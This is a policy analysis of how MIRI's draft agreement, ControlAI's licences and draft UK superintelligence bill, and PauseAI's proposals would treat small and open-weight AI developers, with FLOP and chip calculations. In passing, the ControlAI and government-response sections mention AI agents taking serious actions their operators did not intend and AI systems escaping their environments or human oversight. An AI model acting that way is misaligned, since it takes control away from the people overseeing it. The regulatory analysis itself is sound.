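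The limit applies to chips in the same place, even if their owner uses them separately. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would put all three over it. Chips in different places count together if they work on a joint task or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The drafters chose that speed partly to make it difficult to spread one training run over many small clusters.

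The 16-chip limit is very strict compared with existing law. At the assumed speed, a cluster that size would take 200 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The limit makes sense only alongside MIRI's own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which an owner with 64 chips could reach in six months. Scher and colleagues have also considered lowering the limit to eight chips, which the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had described as clearly safe. That would lengthen the time needed to reach 10^22 FLOP to about two weeks.

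MIRI admits that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. MIRI's timetable, in an appendix, allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the agreement itself gives countries only 120 days. Owners would have to report these clusters from the start, so for a while the rule would depend mostly on their honesty.

It is less clear whether small developers could buy new chips. The agreement allows people to keep small numbers of AI chips outside monitored facilities, but a separate article on chip production would have officials track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, that article would prevent private owners from getting new chips. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because elsewhere they expect countries to watch private sales for signs that someone is building a large cluster. They leave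 the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. If that definition included powerful gaming cards, the amount of unrestricted training people could do might shrink as their old hardware wore out.

### Exemptions and quick changes

Like the earlier treaty, the agreement allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the director-general considers safe. An exemption could either let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body would grant exemptions, but the United States or China could veto them.

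These exemptions apply to kinds of work, and none is specifically for universities or open-weight developers. An open medical model could qualify, but an official might hesitate to let a developer publish one trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, since anyone could then fine-tune it for another purpose. The agreement doesn't address this case.

Exemptions matter more because the drafters define AI broadly. They concede that their definition may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. Under the current wording, a very large training run for image recognition would need an exemption, although research on specific applications is otherwise unrestricted and even encouraged.

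The director-general could also shrink the free band overnight, using an emergency power that covers the FLOP thresholds, the 16-chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research. The council must confirm any change after thirty days. It would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could let the change lapse. The agreement has no transition rule for runs already under way. If the director-general lowered the first threshold to 10^21 FLOP, a student halfway through a lawful run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would apparently have to stop and ask for approval.

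### What changed between MIRI's two drafts

The treaty on If Anyone Builds It has the same FLOP thresholds and 16-chip limit as the November agreement. It mainly changes who decides and which research is illegal.

| | Draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | An international agency | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| If nobody answers | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | No approval |
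| Techniques in approved runs | No whitelist | Only those on the whitelist |
| Who learns the details of a run | The agency, which tells governments only about violations | The technical body, which informs the United States and China |
| Who grants exemptions | The council, by a two-thirds vote of its 15 members | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Who can extend an emergency change | A majority of the council members voting | The United States and China together |

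The 30-day rule set no firm limit, because the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. But it had to announce each extension, and governments could appeal against excessive delays. Under the agreement, inspectors can block a training run by doing nothing. The United States or China could also use its veto to hold back the other's companies, or to keep a third country from training a model in that country's language. The affected government could raise a dispute, but the same two countries make up the council that would hear it.

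Scher and colleagues made this change because they expect the two powers to insist on checking compliance themselves. They may well be right, and the change would probably make the agreement easier to sign. The burden would fall mainly on developers in other countries, who would need permission from two foreign governments.

The agreement restricts less research than the earlier draft treaty. The treaty restricted all improvements to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient, including more efficient to use. It also restricted training methods designed for consumer hardware, an area where people who work with open models are especially active. The agreement restricts better training methods for general-purpose systems only if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It restricts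 methods for training across scattered computers if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

In the commentary that accompanies the agreement, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to any work that could make training more efficient, which is harder to reconcile with the article's narrower wording. A student who found a way to fine-tune models with 20% less memory would probably comply with the article but not with the commentary. A division of the technical body would decide such cases and could also change what the ban covers.

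### Could a developer publish the weights?

Developers would be free to publish weights only because the agreement does not prohibit it. Articles IX to XV cover enforcement of the research ban, inspections, disputes, the use of force, model testing, amendments and withdrawal, and none of them restricts the release of a lawfully trained model. The closest is Article XIII, under which the technical body may test any model from a reported run. The tests are meant to show whether the thresholds need changing, and the article does not let the technical body stop a release.

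The appendices add little. Besides the brief suggestion of US–Chinese standards for open weights, Appendix B recommends better security at AI projects, to keep models away from terrorists and rogue states, and a US government assessment of open-source models. Appendix C presents a hypothetical path to the agreement. At one stage, the two countries would notify each other before major training runs and "deployments" above some agreed size. If publishing weights counts as deployment, the developer of a large open model might have to tell its government first. But the final agreement has no such rule for deployments.

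Officials could still prevent publication. An inspector who opposed open weights could refuse to approve a run above 10^22 FLOP unless the developer promised to keep the model private. The United States and China could also amend the agreement, without a vote by the other members, to restrict publishing. Neither method would work as easily against a developer who stayed below 10^22 FLOP, because nobody would review the run and an amendment would come too late for weights already online.

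The research ban is the only rule in the draft that might apply to releasing a model. Article VIII forbids countries from sharing banned research, including by publishing, hosting or teaching it. The ban has no minimum size, so someone could break the law by using a banned method to train a model with 10^21 FLOP, far below the first threshold.

Suppose a small group finds a training method that cuts the compute needed for a capable general model tenfold, and uses it to train a model below 10^22 FLOP. Publishing a paper or code that explains the method would almost certainly be illegal. Publishing only the weights is less clearly illegal. The article restricts improvements in methods, and weights usually don't reveal how they were trained, so the group could argue that it had published a product rather than research. A prosecutor could answer that a new architecture is itself a method, and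 that the group would have to reveal it for anyone to run the model. If the prosecutor was right, a website that hosted the files might also be sharing banned research.

This problem should rarely arise for models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors would already have checked that the training code used only whitelisted techniques. The risk also seems low for ordinary small models trained with well-known methods. People who experiment below 10^22 FLOP would be most exposed, because nobody would check their methods in advance. They could ask the technical body for a ruling, but they would then lose some of the benefit of not needing approval. MIRI's technical governance team has since addressed how to check compliance in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which it describes as early work.

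### MIRI's earlier advice on open weights

MIRI used to propose a rule about publishing models. When the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for comments on open model weights in early 2024, MIRI (2024) replied that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It argued that nobody can undo a release, that users may later discover abilities the developer missed, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

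MIRI didn't oppose all open models. It thought the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it saw outside safety research as an important reason to make them more open. For stronger models, it suggested that the government help researchers study a model's internal workings without the developer releasing the weights. In the submission, MIRI also wanted regulators to be able to lower compute thresholds quickly as algorithms improved, which is an early form of the emergency power in the agreement.

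MIRI suggested that testers check whether a model was safe to release by trying to get its help with dangerous tasks, such as developing biological weapons, using every feasible technique to improve its performance. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had seen its full abilities, the developer could consider the weights safe from misuse. MIRI wanted separate tests for harm a model might cause on its own. It added that there was not yet a rigorous way to weigh the harms of a release against its benefits, so a cautious regulator could have used the same advice to block almost any powerful open model.

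The 2025 agreement is stricter about training but contains no such test for publication. That fits its main purpose, since publishing a model too weak to lead to superintelligence doesn't make it much more likely to do so. But it does less to address the concern about weapons. A developer could train a biology model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, get it approved and publish the weights, even if the model would have failed MIRI's 2024 test. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to check models for dangerous abilities in specific fields and to look at their training data. If it found such abilities only after training had finished, however, it would have no clear power to stop the developer from publishing the weights.

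## What would ControlAI's licences and UK bill leave free?

ControlAI's 2025 licensing proposal would let anyone train a new model with up to 10^25 FLOP without a licence, ten times the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. The later UK bill has no compute limit. It would ban systems that could overpower or evade the state, which no small open model comes close to doing. But some of its offences, and rules it would let the home secretary make, could apply to a model of any size.

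### Licences for large models

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. Countries would first pass national laws, including licensing for models above a certain size, and later set up international institutions to maintain the arrangement. The authors' summary doesn't give a figure for that size, list any exemptions or mention open release.

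ControlAI's brief for British politicians, written a year later, is more specific. Under its plan, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models on a voluntary basis, would become a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including a way to shut down a system that posed an unacceptable danger. Cloud companies and data centres that operated more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers were. An application licence would cover people who build on a model that has a training licence.

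The training threshold is high compared with what open models have used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 40% of that amount, gpt-oss-120B about half, and the 8-billion-parameter example 7%. A developer could therefore train another model like R1 without permission, whereas MIRI's agreement would forbid training it.

The compute licence depends on a data centre's speed. With 16-bit numbers, 10^17 FLOP per second corresponds to roughly a hundred H100s, six times MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. (It would be about fifty if the regulator counted the faster 8-bit operations, and the brief doesn't settle which.) At half its peak speed, a data centre just below the limit would need more than six years to reach the training threshold:

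10^25 ÷ (0.5 × 10^17) = 2 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6.3 years

So nobody could easily use unlicensed hardware to train a model that needs a licence. The same data centre could train the 8-billion-parameter example in about 167 days, and neither its owner nor the developer would need a licence. Most small developers rent their chips. A large cloud provider would have to identify them, but they wouldn't need permission for a run below 10^25 FLOP.

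The regulator's board could change these figures. The brief also says companies would have to follow safety rules if their models exceeded "general intelligence benchmarks", which are tests of broad ability, but it doesn't name a test or a score. A small model that did unusually well on such a test might be regulated despite its low FLOP count.

### Would publishing the weights need a licence?

None of the three licences covers publishing weights. Someone who trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP could apparently publish it without contacting the regulator. But the regulator would set safety standards for deployment, and these could later include rules for open releases.

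Publishing a larger model would be harder. No developer can promise to shut down copies on other people's computers, so one who planned to publish might struggle to get a training licence. After publication, everyone who used the model to build a product would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic for minor changes, but thousands of people might still have to apply. A smaller model would be simpler to build on if the regulator let people build freely on models that had never needed a licence.

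### Bans that apply at any size

The brief also contains four prohibitions, and ControlAI explicitly applies them to models below the thresholds too. AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. They must not escape their designated environments, or connect to outside systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe. They should not improve or develop other AI systems. Finally, nobody should develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case (a reasoned argument that it is safe) covering any "capabilities of concern".

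Small open models are not close to surpassing human intelligence. The ban on AI that improves other AI is a bigger problem for them, because people who train small models often use larger ones to write training data or grade answers, as in distillation. Read literally, the ban would make this use of larger models illegal even for a model trained on a single graphics card. ControlAI probably meant systems that improve themselves with little human help, but the brief doesn't make that distinction.

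The burden of making a safety case would depend on the regulator, which might accept a one-page explanation that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or might demand tests that cost more than the training did. In a version of the brief for use in any country, ControlAI adds that the regulator could revoke the licences of developers who break the prohibitions, delete their AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

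### From a FLOP limit to a definition

By the end of 2025, supporters of regulation in Britain were asking for an outright ban. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a law that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal and set up a regulatory regime to enforce the ban. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposed amendment that defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sobel, who argued for that amendment, later introduced the bill.

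The bill's definition depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities. It keeps the emphasis on national security but drops the word "autonomously". The wording Out-Law quoted when Sobel introduced the bill differs from ControlAI's earlier draft by one word ("capability" for "capabilities"), so at least this part of the draft seems to have been kept.

Despite the name, a system could meet the definition without being cleverer than people at most things or acting alone. A specialised hacking model of any size might qualify if it let a hostile group paralyse the police.

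The definition names the police and the intelligence services among those authorities, but they get no exemption. The bans also bind the Crown, so the state's own agencies could not lawfully build such a system either. The draft mentions the police and the intelligence services again in a section on emergency plans, under which the home secretary would coordinate their response if somebody built one.

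The draft also doesn't exempt universities, charities, hobbyists or open-weight developers. Their work would be free only where it falls outside the offences, several of which cover much more than superintelligence.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty | Could it involve a model that isn't superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligent system or facilitating its development, intentionally or recklessly | Life in prison; for an organisation, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Yes, because certain work on weaker models counts as facilitating |
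| Deploying or operating a superintelligent system | The same | No |
| Working towards automated AI research | The same | Yes |
| Ignoring precautions that the home secretary prescribes | A fine, at a level that the home secretary sets | Yes |
| Disobeying a suspension notice or an emergency direction | Two years in prison, a fine or both | Yes |

For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum fine for the most serious offences would still be £18 million.

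### Monitoring compute without limiting it

The draft also regulates what it calls precursors to superintelligence, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants. The home secretary would have to list compute as a precursor resource. This listing would not create a compute threshold, because the draft uses "compute" to mean the capacity of chips that mainly serve AI, not the FLOP in a training run, and sets no limit on how much anyone may use.

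Under ControlAI's draft UK bill, the home secretary could designate chip suppliers and cloud companies, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. A designated company would have to keep a register of its customers, the amount of compute each received and, as far as it knew, the purpose. The draft sets no minimum amount, so the register would include someone who rented one chip for an afternoon. The company would also have to report its total capacity and the shares of its largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the home secretary if it suspected that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the act.

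The draft counts anyone who "controls" such chips as a supplier, which could include a university with its own cluster. But nobody would need permission to buy, rent or use chips. In this respect the bill is more lenient than the 2025 licences or MIRI's agreement.

### Skills that the home secretary would have to restrict

Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, such as hacking without meaningful human control, would be a crime. A developer could also commit the offence without intending such an improvement.

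If somebody's work materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The reference to resources should help small groups, since a court could hardly expect a student to run the tests that a large company runs.

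Improvements of this kind are common. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister told Parliament that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Making a small model better at programming often makes it better at hacking too, so an open developer could trigger the presumption through ordinary work.

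Publishing a model might also trigger the presumption, which covers activities "materially connected with" an improvement without defining how close the connection must be. If someone fine-tuned a published model for hacking, a prosecutor could argue that the original release was connected with the result. The developer could reply that almost any general model can serve as a starting point, but would then be conceding that the risk was foreseeable.

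Open projects often depend on volunteers who contribute code or data. Under the draft, an individual who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence is guilty of it as well. Volunteers would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

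### How much would depend on later rules?

Most of the practical burden on small developers would come from regulations that nobody has written yet. ControlAI's draft bill would require the home secretary to prescribe precautions for people who develop AI systems. It defines an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which could include a spam filter.

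The regulations would have to include requirements on filtering out training data that could improve a precursor skill, and on ensuring that training doesn't reward such skills. They would also have to cover how to manage harmless abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, and programming is the obvious example. A small group could probably filter out hacking manuals with a shared tool, but restricting how well open models can program would be far more damaging, because programming is one of their main uses.

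The draft contains some protection against excessive rules. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk that their work will materially improve a precursor skill. Before making the regulations, the home secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats and explain why the rules go no further than those threats require. The home secretary must then review the assessment at least every six months. Under these provisions, a home secretary could probably justify either exempting every model below 10^24 FLOP or making every developer filter their data.

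Parliament would have little control over the precautions. They would become law unless MPs or peers voted to reject them, which they almost never do, and neither House could amend them. But adding a new precursor skill to the list would require both Houses to vote for it.

Even a numerical limit in the regulations would not give a developer complete certainty. The home secretary could name test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but a low score would not rule one out. A developer exempt from the precautions could still commit the main offence, although following the rules should make it much harder to convict them of recklessness.

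A skill counts as a precursor only once regulations specify it, and the draft sets no deadline for making them. Until they are made, developers would know that a serious offence was coming but not exactly what it would cover. The draft's clause on fines for ignoring the precautions also refers to the wrong subsection, one about the home secretary's duty to review the assessment. A parliamentary committee would presumably correct this.

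### The ban on automated AI research

The draft bill's rules on "accelerants" are the part most likely to catch an open developer with no interest in superintelligence. Accelerants are technical goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The home secretary would have to list automated AI research as one of them, and anyone who intentionally worked towards it could then go to prison for life.

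The definition covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Its examples include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, and producing training data to improve them. The definition has no minimum size, so a group that built an open-source agent to design and train tiny language models overnight could commit the offence, even if none of those models could be used for anything dangerous.

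Under the bill, a system has material autonomy only if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The bill would therefore probably allow a student to choose a method, ask a larger model to write practice questions and then train a small model on them. The bill is narrower here than the 2025 brief, which would prohibit the same work if read literally.

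It is harder to tell what would happen to someone who publishes a model that is good at running experiments by itself. The offence concerns the aim of enabling such research, so a developer who trained the model for that purpose would be at risk. A developer who trained a general programming assistant could say that other people chose to use it that way. Since the same weights can serve both purposes, a court might have to rely on the developer's emails and marketing to establish intent.

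### Models from abroad

The offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. Someone who directs that work counts as taking part in it. ControlAI's draft specifically protects people whose activities are wholly abroad. A Chinese or American company could therefore train a strong open model and publish it on a foreign website without breaking British law. People in Britain could download and use the model unless it met the definition of superintelligence.

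The draft bill would give British users more freedom than British developers. Someone in Leeds could run a foreign model with excellent hacking skills but might commit a crime by training a weaker one. To address this imbalance, the draft would require the home secretary to seek an international ban. Without one, the bill's rules on precursor skills would do little to limit which models people can download.

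### Do open developers gain from a ban based on capabilities?

Changing from FLOP limits to capabilities removes some obstacles. Nobody would need a licence, and a developer could train and publish an open model with more than 10^25 FLOP if doing so involved none of the precursor offences. A definition based on danger also stays equally strict when training methods improve, whereas a fixed FLOP limit becomes stricter or looser in effect.

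But developers could no longer rely on a figure they can calculate before training. They would have to test a model during or after training to find out whether it showed a "meaningful increase" in the ability to manipulate people.

Large companies can pay for tests and lawyers, so the uncertainty would burden small groups most. The draft would reduce this burden with a scheme for people who report accidental results, but only if they had taken the measures prescribed by regulation. A clear exemption for small models would help more. For example, the bill could set a FLOP figure below which neither the precautions nor the precursor offences apply, while still banning everyone from developing superintelligence. The drafters may have left out such a figure because they expect small models to become more dangerous, but the home secretary could lower it by regulation if that happened.

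ControlAI's draft and its 2025 brief don't mention open-weight models. Its campaign says specialised AI can "boost growth, innovation, and public services", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. That is more reassuring for someone who publishes a model for reading medical scans than for someone who publishes a small general chatbot, which is neither specialised nor anywhere near superintelligence.

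### How the government and critics have responded

Ministers declined to support the bill on the grounds that it wasn't the "right approach", according to Figueiredo. Neither Figueiredo nor Stan reports any public objection from ministers that it would harm open-source developers or small firms.

Earlier statements give some idea of their thinking. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in a written answer that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but the government had to take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan's statement in September 2026 was more worried, and described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. But Narayan also wanted Britain to develop and use the most advanced AI,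 which would be difficult under a bill that criminalises so much work on AI's abilities.

The bill's supporters want the government to go further. Stan reports that about 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister asking for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests cannot protect the country. He recommends a national ban followed by a coalition of states, but doesn't discuss how a ban should treat smaller models.

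MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use bills like this one to draw attention to an issue. Sobel expected this bill to "compel the government to reckon with the threats". Its exact wording still matters, because the same gaps could turn up in a bill with a better chance of passing. Out-Law reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

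Critics of AI licensing have raised a more basic objection, that governments cannot keep capable open models from spreading. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* estimated that someone could train a model like Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, for less than a million dollars. Falcon's training used fewer than 400 graphics processors for two months. The know-how was already widespread, and training costs were falling. An image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper to train between 2012 and 2019.

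ControlAI's 2025 proposal doesn't try to license every capable language model, which is the kind of plan the objection is strong against. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover models as cheap to train as Falcon. The critics accept that licensing only the most powerful models may be more feasible, but they doubt it would work unless every capable developer complied. Their criticism applies more to the UK bill, because its precursor offences have no minimum size. To enforce them consistently, the authorities would have to find small groups working on ordinary hardware, but the draft doesn't let inspectors enter private homes.

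## What would PauseAI's demands leave free?

PauseAI's February 2025 proposal would require developers to get an international agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. It would also ban training any new general model expected to exceed roughly GPT-4's level, unless its safety could be guaranteed. Many open models are already past that level. PauseAI nevertheless describes its demand as a ban on only the largest systems, and the proposal doesn't mention open weights.

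### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to "the most powerful"

The GPT-4 limit predates PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this call did not imply a ban on all AI research or on using systems already on the market. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

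PauseAI's October 2024 proposal kept the GPT-4 limit but replaced the six-month pause with one that would last until people knew how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The February 2025 version dropped GPT-4 from the headline but left the limits on training almost unchanged. It also replaced the requirement that every UN member state sign a treaty with a call for a faster process that no single country could veto.

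In the latest version, from April 2026, PauseAI names the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and adds the veto over superhuman systems. A large enough coalition of countries could object even to the instructions or values a developer had given such a system.

PauseAI has changed its *FAQ* in a similar way. An earlier version called for a ban on "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", while a later one calls for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems". In both versions, PauseAI assures readers that almost all existing AI, and most future models, would remain legal. That is probably true if every model is counted, since most are small and specialised, but it is much less accurate for the general-purpose open models that people download to write text or code.

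### Three tests, any of which is enough

In October 2024, PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if people expected it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. In February 2025, PauseAI replaced the last criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so this barely changed the threshold.

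By itself, the compute test would be lenient. It uses the same figure as ControlAI's 2025 training licence. To reach it, a developer would have to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples on an enormous amount of text:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 14 times the 15 trillion tokens in the original example.

The parameter test mainly affects very large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For example, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses 30 billion per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is roughly a quarter of the compute limit, but the model still exceeds the parameter limit.

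For smaller models, only the capability test matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about an eighth of the permitted parameters, took about half the permitted compute, and fits on a single H100. But OpenAI reported that it scored 90% on MMLU, so under the 2025 text nobody could train a similar model from scratch without guaranteeing its safety. Open models have since surpassed GPT-4 by a much wider margin. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was on par with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

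A fixed score also affects smaller and smaller projects over time, because better training methods let developers reach it with less compute. PauseAI doesn't think these projects are the main danger. It says in its FAQ that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. It could defend the low limit as a safety margin, since nobody knows where the danger begins. The exception for models with guaranteed safety wouldn't help small developers much, because nobody knows how to guarantee safety. PauseAI concedes that this technical problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train these systems.

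The MMLU test is more precise than the comparison with GPT-4, which did not specify how to treat a model that was better at mathematics but worse at translation. But it is also easier to get around. A developer could lower a model's score by leaving some of the exam's subjects out of the training data, without making the model any worse at programming. The same model can also score above or below 86% depending on how long the testers let it reason. And because the test concerns an expected score, the agency and the developer would have to agree on a forecast before training started.

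### Approval below the pause

A model within all three limits could still need the agency's approval if it exceeded PauseAI's example of a billion parameters. A developer might train a model of that size on 20 billion tokens, which makes fairly efficient use of compute:

6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

At the speeds MIRI assumes, one H100 could do this in about a day and a half. So although PauseAI's compute limit for the pause is ten times MIRI's, it could require approval starting at around an eightieth of the compute at which MIRI would.

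Parameter count is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Someone could train a model with 900 million parameters on 30 trillion tokens without needing approval, even though this would use more than a thousand times as much compute as in the calculation above.

| New model | Rule on training in the February 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Below the approval size and within all three limits | No approval |
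| Above the approval size but within all three limits | The agency must approve the run |
| General model over any one of the limits | Allowed only if its safety can be guaranteed |
| Narrow model | Outside the pause, but the agency may have to approve a large one |

Approval for such small runs would be very hard to enforce. *Is a pause enforceable* (2026), which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, raises the possibility that every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which a training run is too small to police. A run of a day and a half on one chip is surely below that point.

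PauseAI may not have meant the figure very seriously, since it is only an example. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* gives one reason for having approvals, which is to let some AI safety research continue during a pause. The agency could do that without reviewing hobby projects, and it could approve small runs automatically. But the proposal doesn't require this, set a deadline for decisions, or give grounds on which the agency could refuse a model within the limits.

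### Does uploading weights count as deployment?

PauseAI's rule on deployments has no minimum model size. Each deployment would need the agency's approval after testing, including red-teaming, where testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Developers could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

The purpose of the rule suggests that publishing weights should require the agency's approval. Otherwise, a developer could publish an untested model, and the agency would have to find and approve everyone who ran it. Publication is the last point at which the agency could check the model once for all its users.

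The veto in the 2026 version fits better with a narrower meaning of "deployment". PauseAI wants countries to be able to object to a superhuman system's instructions and values. That makes sense for a service that one company runs, but anyone who can download and retrain a model can change both. However "deployment" is defined, the veto would in practice probably rule out publishing a superhuman system's weights, because countries could not use the veto effectively afterwards. It would not affect small open models, which are nowhere near superhuman.

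If publishing does count, open models would probably face stricter tests than closed ones, because testers would have to consider what strangers could make a model do by fine-tuning it. PauseAI also expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change, and an open model could not be recalled when it does. A careful agency might therefore refuse to let a borderline model be released openly, even if it would have approved the same model as a service.

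The agency would also have far too many models to test. A minimum size for deployments, like the one PauseAI suggests for training, would solve most of this problem.

### Narrow AI, copyright and liability

PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow AI in its rule on the pause, but its rule on approvals refers to "AI models" in general. Under a literal reading, a hospital that wanted to train an image model with two billion parameters would be exempt from the pause but would still need permission. PauseAI probably didn't intend this. The proposal also doesn't define "narrow", so it is unclear whether a language model that only writes code would qualify.

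PauseAI also proposes a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material, partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. The ban could restrict small open language models more than any of the thresholds would. Copyright arises automatically in most countries, so it covers most recent text on the web, including Wikipedia, whose contributors keep their copyright but let anyone reuse the text. The demand has no exception for research or for material that the owner has licensed, so a developer who followed it literally would be left mostly with old books and some government documents.

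A legislature that banned training on copyrighted material would probably still allow licensed material. That would help companies that can afford licences, but a volunteer project might still have to rely on free text. PauseAI says the ban would slow growing inequality, but it could increase inequality among developers. The ban would also be easiest to enforce against developers who publish their training data, as some of the most open projects do.

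The proposed liability for crimes has no minimum model size either, and PauseAI doesn't limit it to careless developers. A company that hosts its own model can look for signs of misuse and close accounts, but someone who has published weights can do neither. They might be liable for what a stranger's modified version did if a court still considered them its creator.

PauseAI lists copyright and liability separately from its measures for the treaty, so governments could adopt the pause without them. It is more tentative about its long-term ideas, which include limiting the publication of new training algorithms and slowing improvements in computer hardware. These ideas are meant for a time when people might be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. In the 2026 version, PauseAI compares the limits on publication to those in biosecurity. Such limits would first affect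 people who publish their methods along with their weights.

### The two PauseAI organisations

PauseAI's FAQ has no entry on open-source models. The most direct statement on the subject comes from Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

In September 2023, Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters demanded that Meta stop publishing its models' weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation", according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, Elmore (2023) argued that Meta's models were unsafe because anyone could remove their safety measures. One commenter pointed out that Meta also released versions that had never had any safety training. Elmore had not known this and agreed to adjust the wording. Others thought that open models might do more good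 than harm by giving safety researchers something to study, particularly as Meta was behind the leading companies.

Elmore found it harder than expected to explain the problem with publishing weights, even to knowledgeable people, and planned to focus the next several events on a pause instead. People with different worries about AI could support a pause, while the release of weights was "more of a one-off issue". At least in Elmore's case, open weights became a lower priority because they were hard to campaign on, not because Elmore had decided that publishing them was safe.

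The formal demands of PauseAI and PauseAI US don't seem to differ on open models. PauseAI US says the general message of its protests is a pause on frontier training, "in line with the PauseAI proposal". PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US in 2026, but the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) is about whether campaigners should attack the character of people who work on AI.

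Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that most groups worried about superintelligence have stayed neutral on open weights. A few have proposed policies that would conflict with open models, but they present this as collateral damage. PauseAI's capability test is one such policy, though PauseAI doesn't mention its effect on open models.

### Should a campaign settle the details?

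PauseAI is a protest movement and has good reasons to keep its demand short. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* reduces the demand to a global halt on frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Governments would have to negotiate the exact limits anyway. PauseAI's own example is the treaty that banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and only set limits on particular chemicals two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

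A campaign can also succeed without getting its treaty. PauseAI US expects most of its impact to come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible. Whether the approval limit is one billion parameters or a hundred billion hardly matters for that purpose. Detailed limits also go out of date, as the GPT-4 comparison did.

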